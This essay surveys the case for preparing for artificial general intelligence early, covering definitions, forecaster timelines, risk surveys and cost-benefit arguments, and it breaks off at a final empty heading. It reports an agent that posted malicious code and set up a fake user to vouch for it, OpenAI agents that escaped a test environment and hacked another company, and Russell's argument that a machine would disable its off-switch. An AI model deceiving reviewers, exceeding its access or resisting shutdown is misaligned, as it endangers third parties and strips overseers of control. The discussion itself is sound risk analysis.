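# Planning for artificial general intelligence before it exists: the asteroid comparison and the cost of waiting

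## What planning for AGI before it exists means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks a person can do. Planning for it before it exists means studying its dangers, measuring how close it is, and setting up safeguards and public bodies to deal with it. Supporters often compare this work to planetary defence, in which astronomers search for asteroids and comets that could hit the Earth and engineers test ways of deflecting them, even though nobody knows of a large impact on its way. In the best-known version of the argument, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that when to start depends on how long a remedy takes to prepare, as well as on how far off the danger is. Critics answer that the work draws attention away from the damage AI systems already do, or that AGI is a fiction, so there is nothing to plan for. Other people think AGI has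 already arrived.

### The main terms

AGI has no generally accepted definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, instead divides AGI into levels. The lowest, "emerging" AGI, covers any system that does about as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better, on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper places ChatGPT at that level.

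People can accept the same test results and still disagree over whether AGI exists, because they define it differently. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), the AI researcher Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto about a test from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, that uses freelance jobs of about 10 hours each. The share of jobs that AI systems did acceptably rose from under 2% to near 40% in the year to November 2026. A general-purpose system with that score is AGI on the Google DeepMind ladder, as ChatGPT was three years earlier. It is not AGI under OpenAI's charter, because it still fails at most of the jobs, and doing a job acceptably falls short of outperforming the person who used to do it.

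Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in almost every intellectual field. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt its development, defines it more strictly in a petition quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In news from 2026, the word may not have either meaning, because Donald Trump uses it as another name for AI, as Common Dreams pointed out.

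The term "transformative AI" lets people discuss advanced AI without arguing about minds. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 by its effects, as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system that ran laboratories well could qualify even if it was bad at understanding jokes.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk in 2002 as a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and nobody, including presidents, can stop them. He thinks many people would probably die. But he also argues that even a takeover everyone survived would end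 human self-determination. If that loss were permanent, it would count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers and users intend. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, as saying in Toronto that "being intelligent and wanting what we want [are] two very different things". Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a current training method that Christiano helped to invent, illustrates the difficulty. People rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that rate well. Those answers usually serve the intended goal, but not always. Christiano gave an example from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. He said an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted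 malicious code to complete its assignment, and when a human maintainer stood in the way, it set up a false user to vouch for the code.

Timelines are estimates of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive. They are best given as probability distributions, for instance a 10% chance by one year and an even chance by a later one, because a single date hides how unsure the forecaster is. Forecasters also have to specify the event, because those who seem to disagree are often predicting different events. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said that superintelligence could emerge in 1 to 10 years, while Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told CBS News that AI would need years, if not decades, to match human skills comprehensively. These forecasts concern different events but still conflict, because matching human skills is easier than reaching superintelligence, and West expects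 it later than the near end of the group's range.

### Predicting AGI, wanting it and planning for it

A planner asks what people would need to have ready if AGI came. A forecaster estimates how likely AGI is and when it might come, and an advocate wants somebody to build it. A person can be any one of these without being the others, and arguments about AGI go wrong when a listener confuses them.

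Planning requires less prediction than people tend to assume. A city can build a flood barrier without forecasting a flood in any particular year. It only has to judge that the chance of a flood is too large to ignore and that it can't build a barrier in the week when the water rises. The same two judgements support planning for AGI, and a planner can make them while thinking AGI is probably decades away. People who mistake planning for a forecast will wrongly think that each missed date refutes it. Planning still requires some prediction, since someone who puts the probability of AGI at zero has no reason to plan for it.

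Planning for AGI is also separate from wanting it. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that would forbid the development of superintelligent systems. They take the prospect seriously enough to legislate on it and want it never to happen. People inside the companies tend to treat the prediction as a justification for building it. They reason that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does, so the only thing left to decide is how to build it safely. Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, called this reasoning "lazy" in November 2026. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduced a follow-up post in which he wrote that the path "is not inevitable". If he is right, a forecast of AGI, unlike a forecast of an asteroid's orbit, is partly a forecast of what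 people will choose, and planning can change those choices.

### What the work consists of

Anticipatory risk work is research, monitoring and institution-building that people do before the dangerous technology exists. Its technical side is mostly alignment research. RLHF is widely used, but Christiano expects it to break down at some point as systems grow more capable, and his Alignment Research Center is working on a theoretical alternative in case present methods fail. He puts the centre's chance of success closer to 10% than 50%, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. At such odds, most projects like this will presumably fail and nobody can say in advance which, which is a reason to start several early.

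Planners measure what AI systems can do to judge how much time they have. CyberGym and ExploitGym, for example, test whether AI agents can find and exploit real weaknesses in software. Limited access to information hinders this work as much as limited methods do. Christiano complained in Toronto that the companies hold the most important information. According to Infobae, he said that three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent weeks at Anthropic going through private data, reached a conclusion similar to his about the pace of progress, and could not publish the results.

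Laws and institutions determine who may act on a measurement. NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı* (2026) describes Hinton's proposal that developers demonstrate a model's safety to an independent body before release, much as drug makers must satisfy a regulator. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called for an international standards body for new models. Neither would be quick to set up. A regulator needs a statute, agreed tests, and staff who understand the systems well enough to reject one.

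Planners also count training people as part of the work, because a doctorate takes years and AI companies compete for the same graduates. Programmes such as MATS aim to train researchers faster by pairing newcomers with experienced alignment researchers. Rob Wiblin, who introduced Christiano's lectures for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, urged listeners who could to look for full-time work on the problem.

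### The concern from Turing to 2023

The worry that machines will take control is about as old as the electronic computer, but for a long time people had no plan for addressing it. Alan Turing said in a 1951 talk that thinking machines, once started, would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He didn't propose a response. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, was more specific in a 1960 article in *Science*. He argued that if people use a machine whose operation they cannot interrupt in time, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. This is essentially what is now called the alignment problem.

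Timing is so hard because AI might be able to improve itself. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described this possibility in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Researchers now use the term recursive self-improvement for AI doing the research that produces better AI.

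In 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote an article with Russell in *The Independent*, prompted by a science-fiction film. They asked readers to imagine that a superior alien civilisation had announced it would arrive in a few decades. Nobody would think it enough to reply that the lights would be on, they argued, yet they thought humanity was doing more or less that with AI. They could name only a few small nonprofit institutes doing serious research on the problem. Their complaint about the lack of preparation did not depend on a specific date for AGI's arrival.

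On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a similar one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, and so did the heads of leading AI companies, including Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement was easy to agree on partly because it left out how AI might cause extinction, when that might happen and how to prevent it. The signatures show that the people building the technology considered the risk a serious subject, but they aren't evidence of how large the risk is.

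### Who treats AGI as a planning matter in late 2026

The most precise request so far came from employees of the leading AI companies. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems, they published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One copy carries 1,171 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that nobody can predict how far this would speed up progress, which might outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It argues that society may then need extra time, but that no company or country wants to slow down alone and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. It therefore asks the US government to support an international effort to develop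 the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signatories want the ability to brake and do not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* correctly reports. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) overstates the request by reporting that they urged the government to slow the pace of development. The narrower request let people sign who disagree about nearly everything else. Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but he signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Dawn Song of Meta, in a comment published in The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*, argued for planning ahead because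 nobody can reliably build the means to brake once a crisis is under way.

Christiano's three lectures followed on 9, 10 and 11 November 2026, at the annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He opened by claiming that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", and he saw meaningful risk even within 6 to 12 months. He also said that no quantitative model supports a number and that any figure is somebody's opinion. He thought the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip if developers took the fastest and easiest route, but he doesn't expect them to, so he hopes for much better odds. Infobae noted that in September he had put the chance of catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. A listener might well take "high risk" to mean more than 15%. He may also have become more pessimistic since September, because over those two months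 he raised his estimate of the chance that AI progress will keep accelerating from one half to about two thirds, based on data he called low-confidence.

Hinton found the lectures frightening. In remarks carried by Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” avertizează*, he explained that he had been saying AI might overtake people within ten years, and then he heard Christiano speak of 18 months. On 13 November Hinton took part in a meeting in Dublin where the European Union's heads of government treated AI as a strategic subject in its own right for the first time. They return to it on 5 February 2027. Hinton's standing gives the warning political weight, but the 18-month estimate is Christiano's and should be counted as one expert's forecast.

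Wang's post of 22 November went further, at least in tone. "Superintelligence is arriving," he wrote, as quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, and he argued that what people do over the next year will matter greatly. Two days earlier Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had said that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Independent mathematicians considered the proof almost certainly valid, according to a *Scientific American* report cited in The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, though scrutiny continued. Wang inferred from the proof that intelligence no longer limits AI, and he thinks the remaining gaps are know-how in particular fields, "plumbing" and experimentation. That is a lot to infer from one proof, which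 a mathematician and a machine produced together, and practical know-how is a good part of most jobs.

Wang asked the industry to leave its "default path" but did not describe another. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, objected that Wang never suggested that Meta would slow down or that the government should make it. Fithian proposed stopping the training of new frontier models immediately and negotiating a deal with China. In a follow-up, Wang pointed to a months-long delay of Meta's Muse model and to Mark Zuckerberg's call for companies to use most of their computing power to serve customers, steps that a company can reverse at any time.

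People disagree about whether AGI already exists. The prominent AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in October 2023 that it did. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said in September 2026 that today's systems are "nowhere near matching or exceeding the general capabilities of humans". In November the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, responding to Wang, denied that superintelligence is coming and said the danger lies with the people who control the software. The disagreement is partly about how to define AGI, as the freelance test suggests, and partly about what the systems can do. Christiano avoids some of it by asking whether AI systems could take control and keep it. People can plan against that without first agreeing on whether the systems of 2026 count as AGI.

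## The argument for starting early

In the 2010s many AI researchers dismissed warnings about superintelligence because they thought it was too far off to matter. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, said worrying about it was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2019 Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that the right time to start work depends on both when the danger will arrive and how long it will take to find a remedy and put it in place. Work on a danger 40 years off can wait for decades if the remedy takes a month, but should start now if it takes 40 years. Russell gave the example of an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, which nobody would ignore until 2068.

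Russell also thought the Mars comparison got the situation wrong. Nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies and governments spend heavily on making AI more capable. He suggested comparing AI to a plan to settle humanity on Mars that left out what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

### The five premises

The timing principle doesn't show by itself that anyone should work on AGI. A trivial problem isn't urgent just because its remedy is slow, and there is no point in starting early on a problem that nobody can do anything about. The full argument needs five premises:

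1. AGI may arrive within the period that people plan for, which for public institutions is the next few decades.
2. If it arrives before people have prepared, it could do vast damage that nobody can undo.
3. Preparation may take a long time, and nobody knows how long.
4. People can do useful work on it now.
5. That work costs little compared with the expected loss.

If all five are true, people should start now. In his article, Russell argues at length for the danger and against the claim that AGI is too remote, but he says much less about cost.

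Most of the well-known objections attack one premise each. Ng's remark attacks premise 1, as does the stronger claim that AGI is impossible or a fiction. People who think they could switch off a dangerous machine, or that machines will have no drive to dominate, deny premise 2. The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker in effect denies premise 3, because he trusts the "culture of safety in advanced societies" to remove serious risks from AI without any special head start. Russell answers that a working safety culture consists of people pointing out how things could fail, so Pinker can't cite it as a reason for them to stop. Premise 4 fails if nobody can usefully study a machine before knowing its design. The distraction objection attacks premise 5 by counting the neglect of present harms as a downside. Two philosophical objections, Pascal's mugging and David Thorstad's criticism of astronomical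 stakes, attack the expected loss that premise 5 relies on.

### An illustrative example

Starting later lowers the chance of finishing preparations before AGI arrives. Suppose, purely for illustration, that preparation takes 10 years and that AGI has a 30% chance of arriving within 10 years and a 45% chance of arriving within 15. If people start now, they have a 70% chance of finishing before AGI arrives. If they start in five years, they finish in year 15, and the chance falls to 55%.

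Let A(t) be the probability that AGI arrives within t years, let T be the preparation time, and let d be the delay before work starts. The chance of being ready in time is 1 − A(T + d), so the delay lowers that chance by A(T + d) − A(T). If preparation takes ten years and work starts five years late, the loss is the chance that AGI arrives in years 10 to 15. If AGI arrived in the next five years, both the early starter and the late one would be unprepared, so confidence that it won't arrive in that period doesn't justify waiting five years.

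The example assumes a known preparation time, which contradicts premise 3. Suppose instead that preparation is equally likely to take 5 years or 15, and that the chance of arrival is 12% within 5 years and 55% within 20. Starting now then gives a 71.5% chance of finishing before arrival, the average of 88% and 55%. Starting in five years gives a 57.5% chance, the average of 70% and 45%. On these numbers the delay lowers the chance by 14 points, about as much as before, so people don't have to know the preparation time to know that waiting substantially lowers the chance of being ready.

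The answer changes a good deal if AGI is close. If there is a 90% chance that it arrives within 10 years and a 95% chance within 15, a ten-year programme started today has only a 10% chance of finishing in time, and waiting five years lowers that to 5%. A planner who believes such numbers should look for remedies that take much less than ten years, or for ways to delay AGI. The calculation also assumes that partial preparation has no value and that work goes equally fast whenever it starts. If waiting five years cut the preparation time from ten years to five, because researchers would then have better systems to study, the programme would finish no later than if it had started today.

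### When forecasters expect AGI

The largest recent survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has run four such surveys since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results of the fourth, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed those invited by mistake. These respondents estimated when the chance of "high-level machine intelligence" would reach 50%.

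The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public. It asks for forecasts specific enough to check and scores their accuracy over time, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) uses answers from April and May. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record on earlier questions. Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who registers. The AI Futures Project relies on its own model and its staff's judgement. It gave its newest forecast on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

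| Forecast | Who answered, and when | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, as given by Portfolio | 1,580 AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts, as given by Portfolio | Same survey | Machines can take over every occupation | 50% by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; median year 2050 if it happens by then |
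| Forecasting Research Institute | Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Same event | Median year 2047 if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus | About 1,800 forecasters, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | About 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Six authors, November 2026 | AI so good at AI research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

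The rows describe different events. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI Futures Project's milestone covers a single occupation, though an important one.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded, even within one survey. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the AI Impacts respondents put the two events 56 years apart, and according to Portfolio the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. It was even wider in 2023, when the dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations (*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*). A method that gives such different answers to such similar questions can't predict a date to within a few years. The results also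 depend on who answers. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues that AI Impacts drew on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns of the opposite bias, because surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

The surveys are better evidence of how opinion is changing. The date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest one. In eight years the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18. The dates also assume that scientific work continues "without major negative disruption", in the wording of AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, so a war or a long pause in AI research would push them back.

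Even the slow forecasts are fairly near. Multiplying the expert panel's 80% by one half gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 on a strict definition, though multiplying medians gives only a crude estimate. The latest date in the table, 2098, is for the automation of every occupation, including physical ones, and it falls within the lifetime of many children alive today. The speed of progress has also surprised experts more than once. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 a quarter of the institute's experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at only 30%. In November 2026, Alpöge and Claude announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which is one of those problems. If the proof holds up, and if a joint proof counts, it came 14 years before the 2040 date. The institute has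 said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The fast forecasts deserve more suspicion than the slow ones, because they depend on one recent finding. METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's own scenario of very rapid progress. Before that, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. Less than a year earlier, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had moved the group's forecast the other way, putting the full automation of coding three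 to five years later than the previous model had. Because these forecasts can move by years within months, neither the fast nor the slow ones can be precise.

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but he then objected to the conclusions forecasters drew from them. The AI Futures Project put the chance of AI that matches or beats top experts at virtually all mental tasks by the end of 2027 at 35–65%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR measured progress towards automating AI research. People who expect a long wait mostly say that the difficulty comes afterwards, for instance in collecting data about work outside AI labs, and METR's report contains no evidence on that. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks tend to use tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or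 wrong. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that the length of real tasks AI completes is growing far more slowly than the charts predict, but he had little comparable data from Anthropic, the company METR wrote about.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He sensibly argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when nothing dramatic happens in 2027. Premise 1 requires only a real chance of AGI within decades, and every group in the table gives one. Few researchers rule AGI out. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 3.9% of the 103 researchers polled by the trade publication Cybernews in October 2026 said that nobody could build it, though the sample is too small for the exact share to mean much.

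### Why the damage could be irreversible

Premise 2 depends on the claim that a machine with no fear of death might resist being switched off. Russell starts with what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine looks for the best way to achieve it. People can't write down everything they care about, so the objective leaves things out, and a plan that ruins one of those things scores no worse for it. When people notice the damage, they try to correct the machine or turn it off. But a machine that is off achieves nothing, so plans in which nobody can turn it off score higher. A machine capable enough to find such a plan and carry it out will do so.

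Bostrom's example is a machine whose objective is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose it will make 1,000 paperclips if its owner switches it off at noon and a million if it runs all year. Disabling the switch takes time in which it could have made 500, so doing so yields a net gain of 998,500 paperclips. The machine therefore has a reason to disable the switch even if it has no goal of survival and no dislike of its owner.

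Pinker and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, have both objected that machines won't have an instinct for self-preservation or domination unless people build one in. Russell replies that nobody needs to build it in, because it will emerge as a step towards almost any other goal. He also cites Bostrom's orthogonality thesis against the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out the right goals for itself. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. For example, making a self-driving car a better driver doesn't make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

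The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society would surely understand that it was causing people problems. Russell accepts that it might, but this understanding would not change the program's behavior if its objective gave those problems no weight.

Russell's argument shows that resisting correction would serve a machine's objective, but whether the machine could succeed depends on how capable it is and what precautions people have taken. Nobody writes a single fixed objective into a modern language model, which learns from text and from people's ratings of its answers, so the argument applies to such a model only as far as training has made it pursue goals persistently. Some agents already do this to a worrying extent. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) cites the 700 or so OpenAI agents that hacked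 into another company in the summer of 2026 while solving a problem. This example supports the step in Russell's argument where a machine takes a harmful route to a goal that people gave it, but it doesn't show a machine resisting correction.

Irreversibility matters because engineers usually learn from accidents. After Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, people were still in charge, so they could shut reactors, change designs and, in Italy's case, give up nuclear power. A machine that prevented people from correcting it would take away their means of learning from the mistake.

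Russell has a remedy in mind, and its state of development is evidence for premise 3. He would build machines that are uncertain about what people want and treat instructions as clues to it. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *Human Compatible* gives the example of a paperclip machine that starts to turn the reviewer's dog into paperclips. The reviewer shouts and lunges for the switch. A machine of Russell's kind would treat this as evidence that it is doing something he doesn't want, so being switched off would serve its own goals better than staying on.

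A machine can learn a person's preferences only if it allows for the patterns they follow. If someone values paperclips at 80 cents at weekends and 12 cents on weekdays, a machine that doesn't allow for the day of the week could not learn this from any amount of evidence, while one that allows for every conceivable pattern would never learn anything general. Russell conceded that there was "no working example" of a system that solves this kind of problem. Nobody can say at this stage of the research how long a solution will take, and companies would still have to build it into commercial products.

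### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

AI Impacts has asked about extinction in every survey since 2016. The 2016 survey asked how likely the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence was to be extremely bad, with human extinction as the example, and the median answer was 5%. From 2022 the group also asked about "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median was 5% in both 2022 and 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 mean as 16.2%, from 1,321 answers. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very large numbers. In the latest survey the median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

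Response rates have fallen from about 21% in 2016 to 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in the latest survey. People who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it. AI Impacts looked for this kind of bias in 2023 and found that most of the groups it compared had responded at similar rates, but it couldn't compare groups by how worried they had been beforehand. The answers are also somewhat inconsistent. In 2023, the median estimate of the chance that AI advances of any kind would cause extinction or disempowerment was 5%. The median was 10% among respondents asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, even though the broader event must be at least as likely.

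*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. Before an event on the subject at Harvard University, attendees gave a mean of 50.5% on a slightly reworded question from the 2023 survey. They had chosen to attend, and they answered more than two years after that survey.

Well-known people in AI estimate the risk of human extinction under different conditions, so their figures are hard to compare. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction from AI within ten years above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Hinton called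 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, but said in the same interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament produced lower numbers. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI this century was about 3% among experts and about 0.4% among superforecasters. These figures exclude permanent disempowerment, so they should be somewhat lower than the AI Impacts ones, but that hardly explains a gap this large. All of these numbers are judgments rather than measured frequencies, but they show that people who have thought about the subject, including its sceptics, seldom put the risk anywhere near as low as one in a million.

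### The break-even condition

Premise 5 compares a cost with an expected loss, and a simple inequality states the comparison. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe, f the share of that risk that the work removes, L the size of the loss and C the cost of the work. The work is worth paying for only if

p × f × L > C.

The condition applies to lesser disasters as well as extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts anonymously rated 24 risks from AI over three rounds in late 2025, seeing one another's reasoning between rounds. They thought 18 of the risks had more than a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic by 2030 if nothing changed. Catastrophic meant, for example, at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts expected cost-effective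 measures to lower every risk, though five would stay above 10% and none would fall below 5%. As an illustration, cutting a 10% chance of a $100 billion loss to 5% would be worth up to $5 billion. Many of these risks come from AI well short of AGI, so the result supports work on AI risk in general more than planning for AGI.

For extinction, it is most useful to solve the inequality for p, because p is the number people trust least. Suppose, again for illustration, that a $10 billion programme would remove 1% of the risk of an event that kills all 8 billion people alive, leaving future generations out of the count. US regulators have usually valued preventing one death at around $10 million. By that standard, the programme is worth funding if p, the chance of the event, is above 1 in 80,000, and even the superforecasters' figure is hundreds of times higher. But the best global health charities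 save a life for about $5,000. The programme is more cost-effective than they are only if p is above 2.5%, which is close to the tournament experts' 3%. If it removes only 0.1% of the risk, p must be above 25%, which is higher than most of the surveyed researchers' estimates.

So premise 5 is easy to defend against someone who asks whether the money is wasted, but harder against someone who has an excellent alternative use for it. That harder dispute depends mostly on f, which nobody has measured. It could even be negative, if safety research helps companies build dangerous systems sooner.

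### Pascal's mugging

A critic may suspect that the break-even condition lets a large enough L justify anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's 2009 version, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with far more money. Pascal doubts him, so the mugger raises the offer until the promised sum, multiplied by the tiny chance that he is honest, exceeds the value of the wallet. If Pascal maximises expected value, he must hand it over, but nearly everyone agrees that something is wrong with this reasoning. The critic says that advocates of work on AGI argue like the mugger, with the threat of extinction in place of the promised money.

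The usual reply is that the probabilities aren't tiny. People insure their houses against fires that are less likely than the superforecasters' 0.4%. This reply is good but limited, because the critic can answer that stating a guess as a round number like 5% or 10% doesn't make it evidence. Hinton's remark that nobody knows how to estimate the risk rather supports the critic.

A better reply is that the mugger can overcome any doubt about his honesty by promising more, whereas the loss in the calculation above is capped at 8 billion lives. Because of that cap, there is a probability below which the programme isn't worth its cost, and the argument would fail if somebody showed that the chance was, for instance, one in a million.

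The critic can still object that p × f, the chance that a particular piece of work prevents the catastrophe, may be tiny for one researcher even if p is 10%. The chance that one vote decides an election or one aircraft inspection prevents a crash is also tiny, but people don't usually think that voters and inspectors are falling for Pascal's mugging. They judge voting and inspection as a whole, because many small contributions add up to a real change in the odds. The comparison works for AI safety only if the field as a whole achieves something, which brings the argument back to premise 4.

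### Thorstad's criticism of astronomical stakes

Some supporters of work on existential risk count the loss of everyone who might live in the future, perhaps over millions of years, as well as the people now alive. They conclude that reducing the risk even slightly has astronomical value. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that this conclusion is hard to reconcile with their belief that the risk is high.

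His simplest model, which he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, gives each century of human existence the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. This is only 4v at a risk of 20% per century, because humanity is unlikely to last long, but nearly 1,000v at a risk of 0.1%.

If somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone, the chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus the expected value of later centuries, a total of v/r. The benefit is therefore f × r × v/r, or fv, which doesn't depend on r. Halving the danger is worth half a century of human existence whether the danger was 20% or 2%. In the break-even condition, a pessimist who raises p also lowers L, because a future as dangerous as the present will probably be short.

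Thorstad tries several ways of rescuing the astronomical conclusion, and the one that works is to assume that the danger is high now but will soon become very low. He calls this the time of perils hypothesis. With a 20% risk this century and 0.1% in each later one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 20 centuries, against a tenth of a century in the simple model. The other changes he tries help much less if the risk stays at 20%. If each century is better than the last, so that value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth only 4.5 times the present century. That rises to about 5 million times if the risk is 0.02%, but such a low estimate is no longer pessimistic. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every century, not just this one, is worth five-ninths of the present century. Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis is poorly supported.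 Supporters of AI safety work often accept it, on the grounds that a superintelligence that stayed under control could help to remove the other dangers, but nobody has shown that it would.

The criticism weakens the case for starting early much less than it weakens the claim of astronomical value. A tenth of a century of human existence is ten years of life for the whole species, which is enormously valuable by any ordinary standard. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may still be worthwhile. He is arguing against people who would defend an action that lowers the risk by a trillionth, and he points out that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good. The criticism does not affect the 1-in-80,000 and 2.5% thresholds, because they are based only on people alive today.

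### What the argument can justify spending

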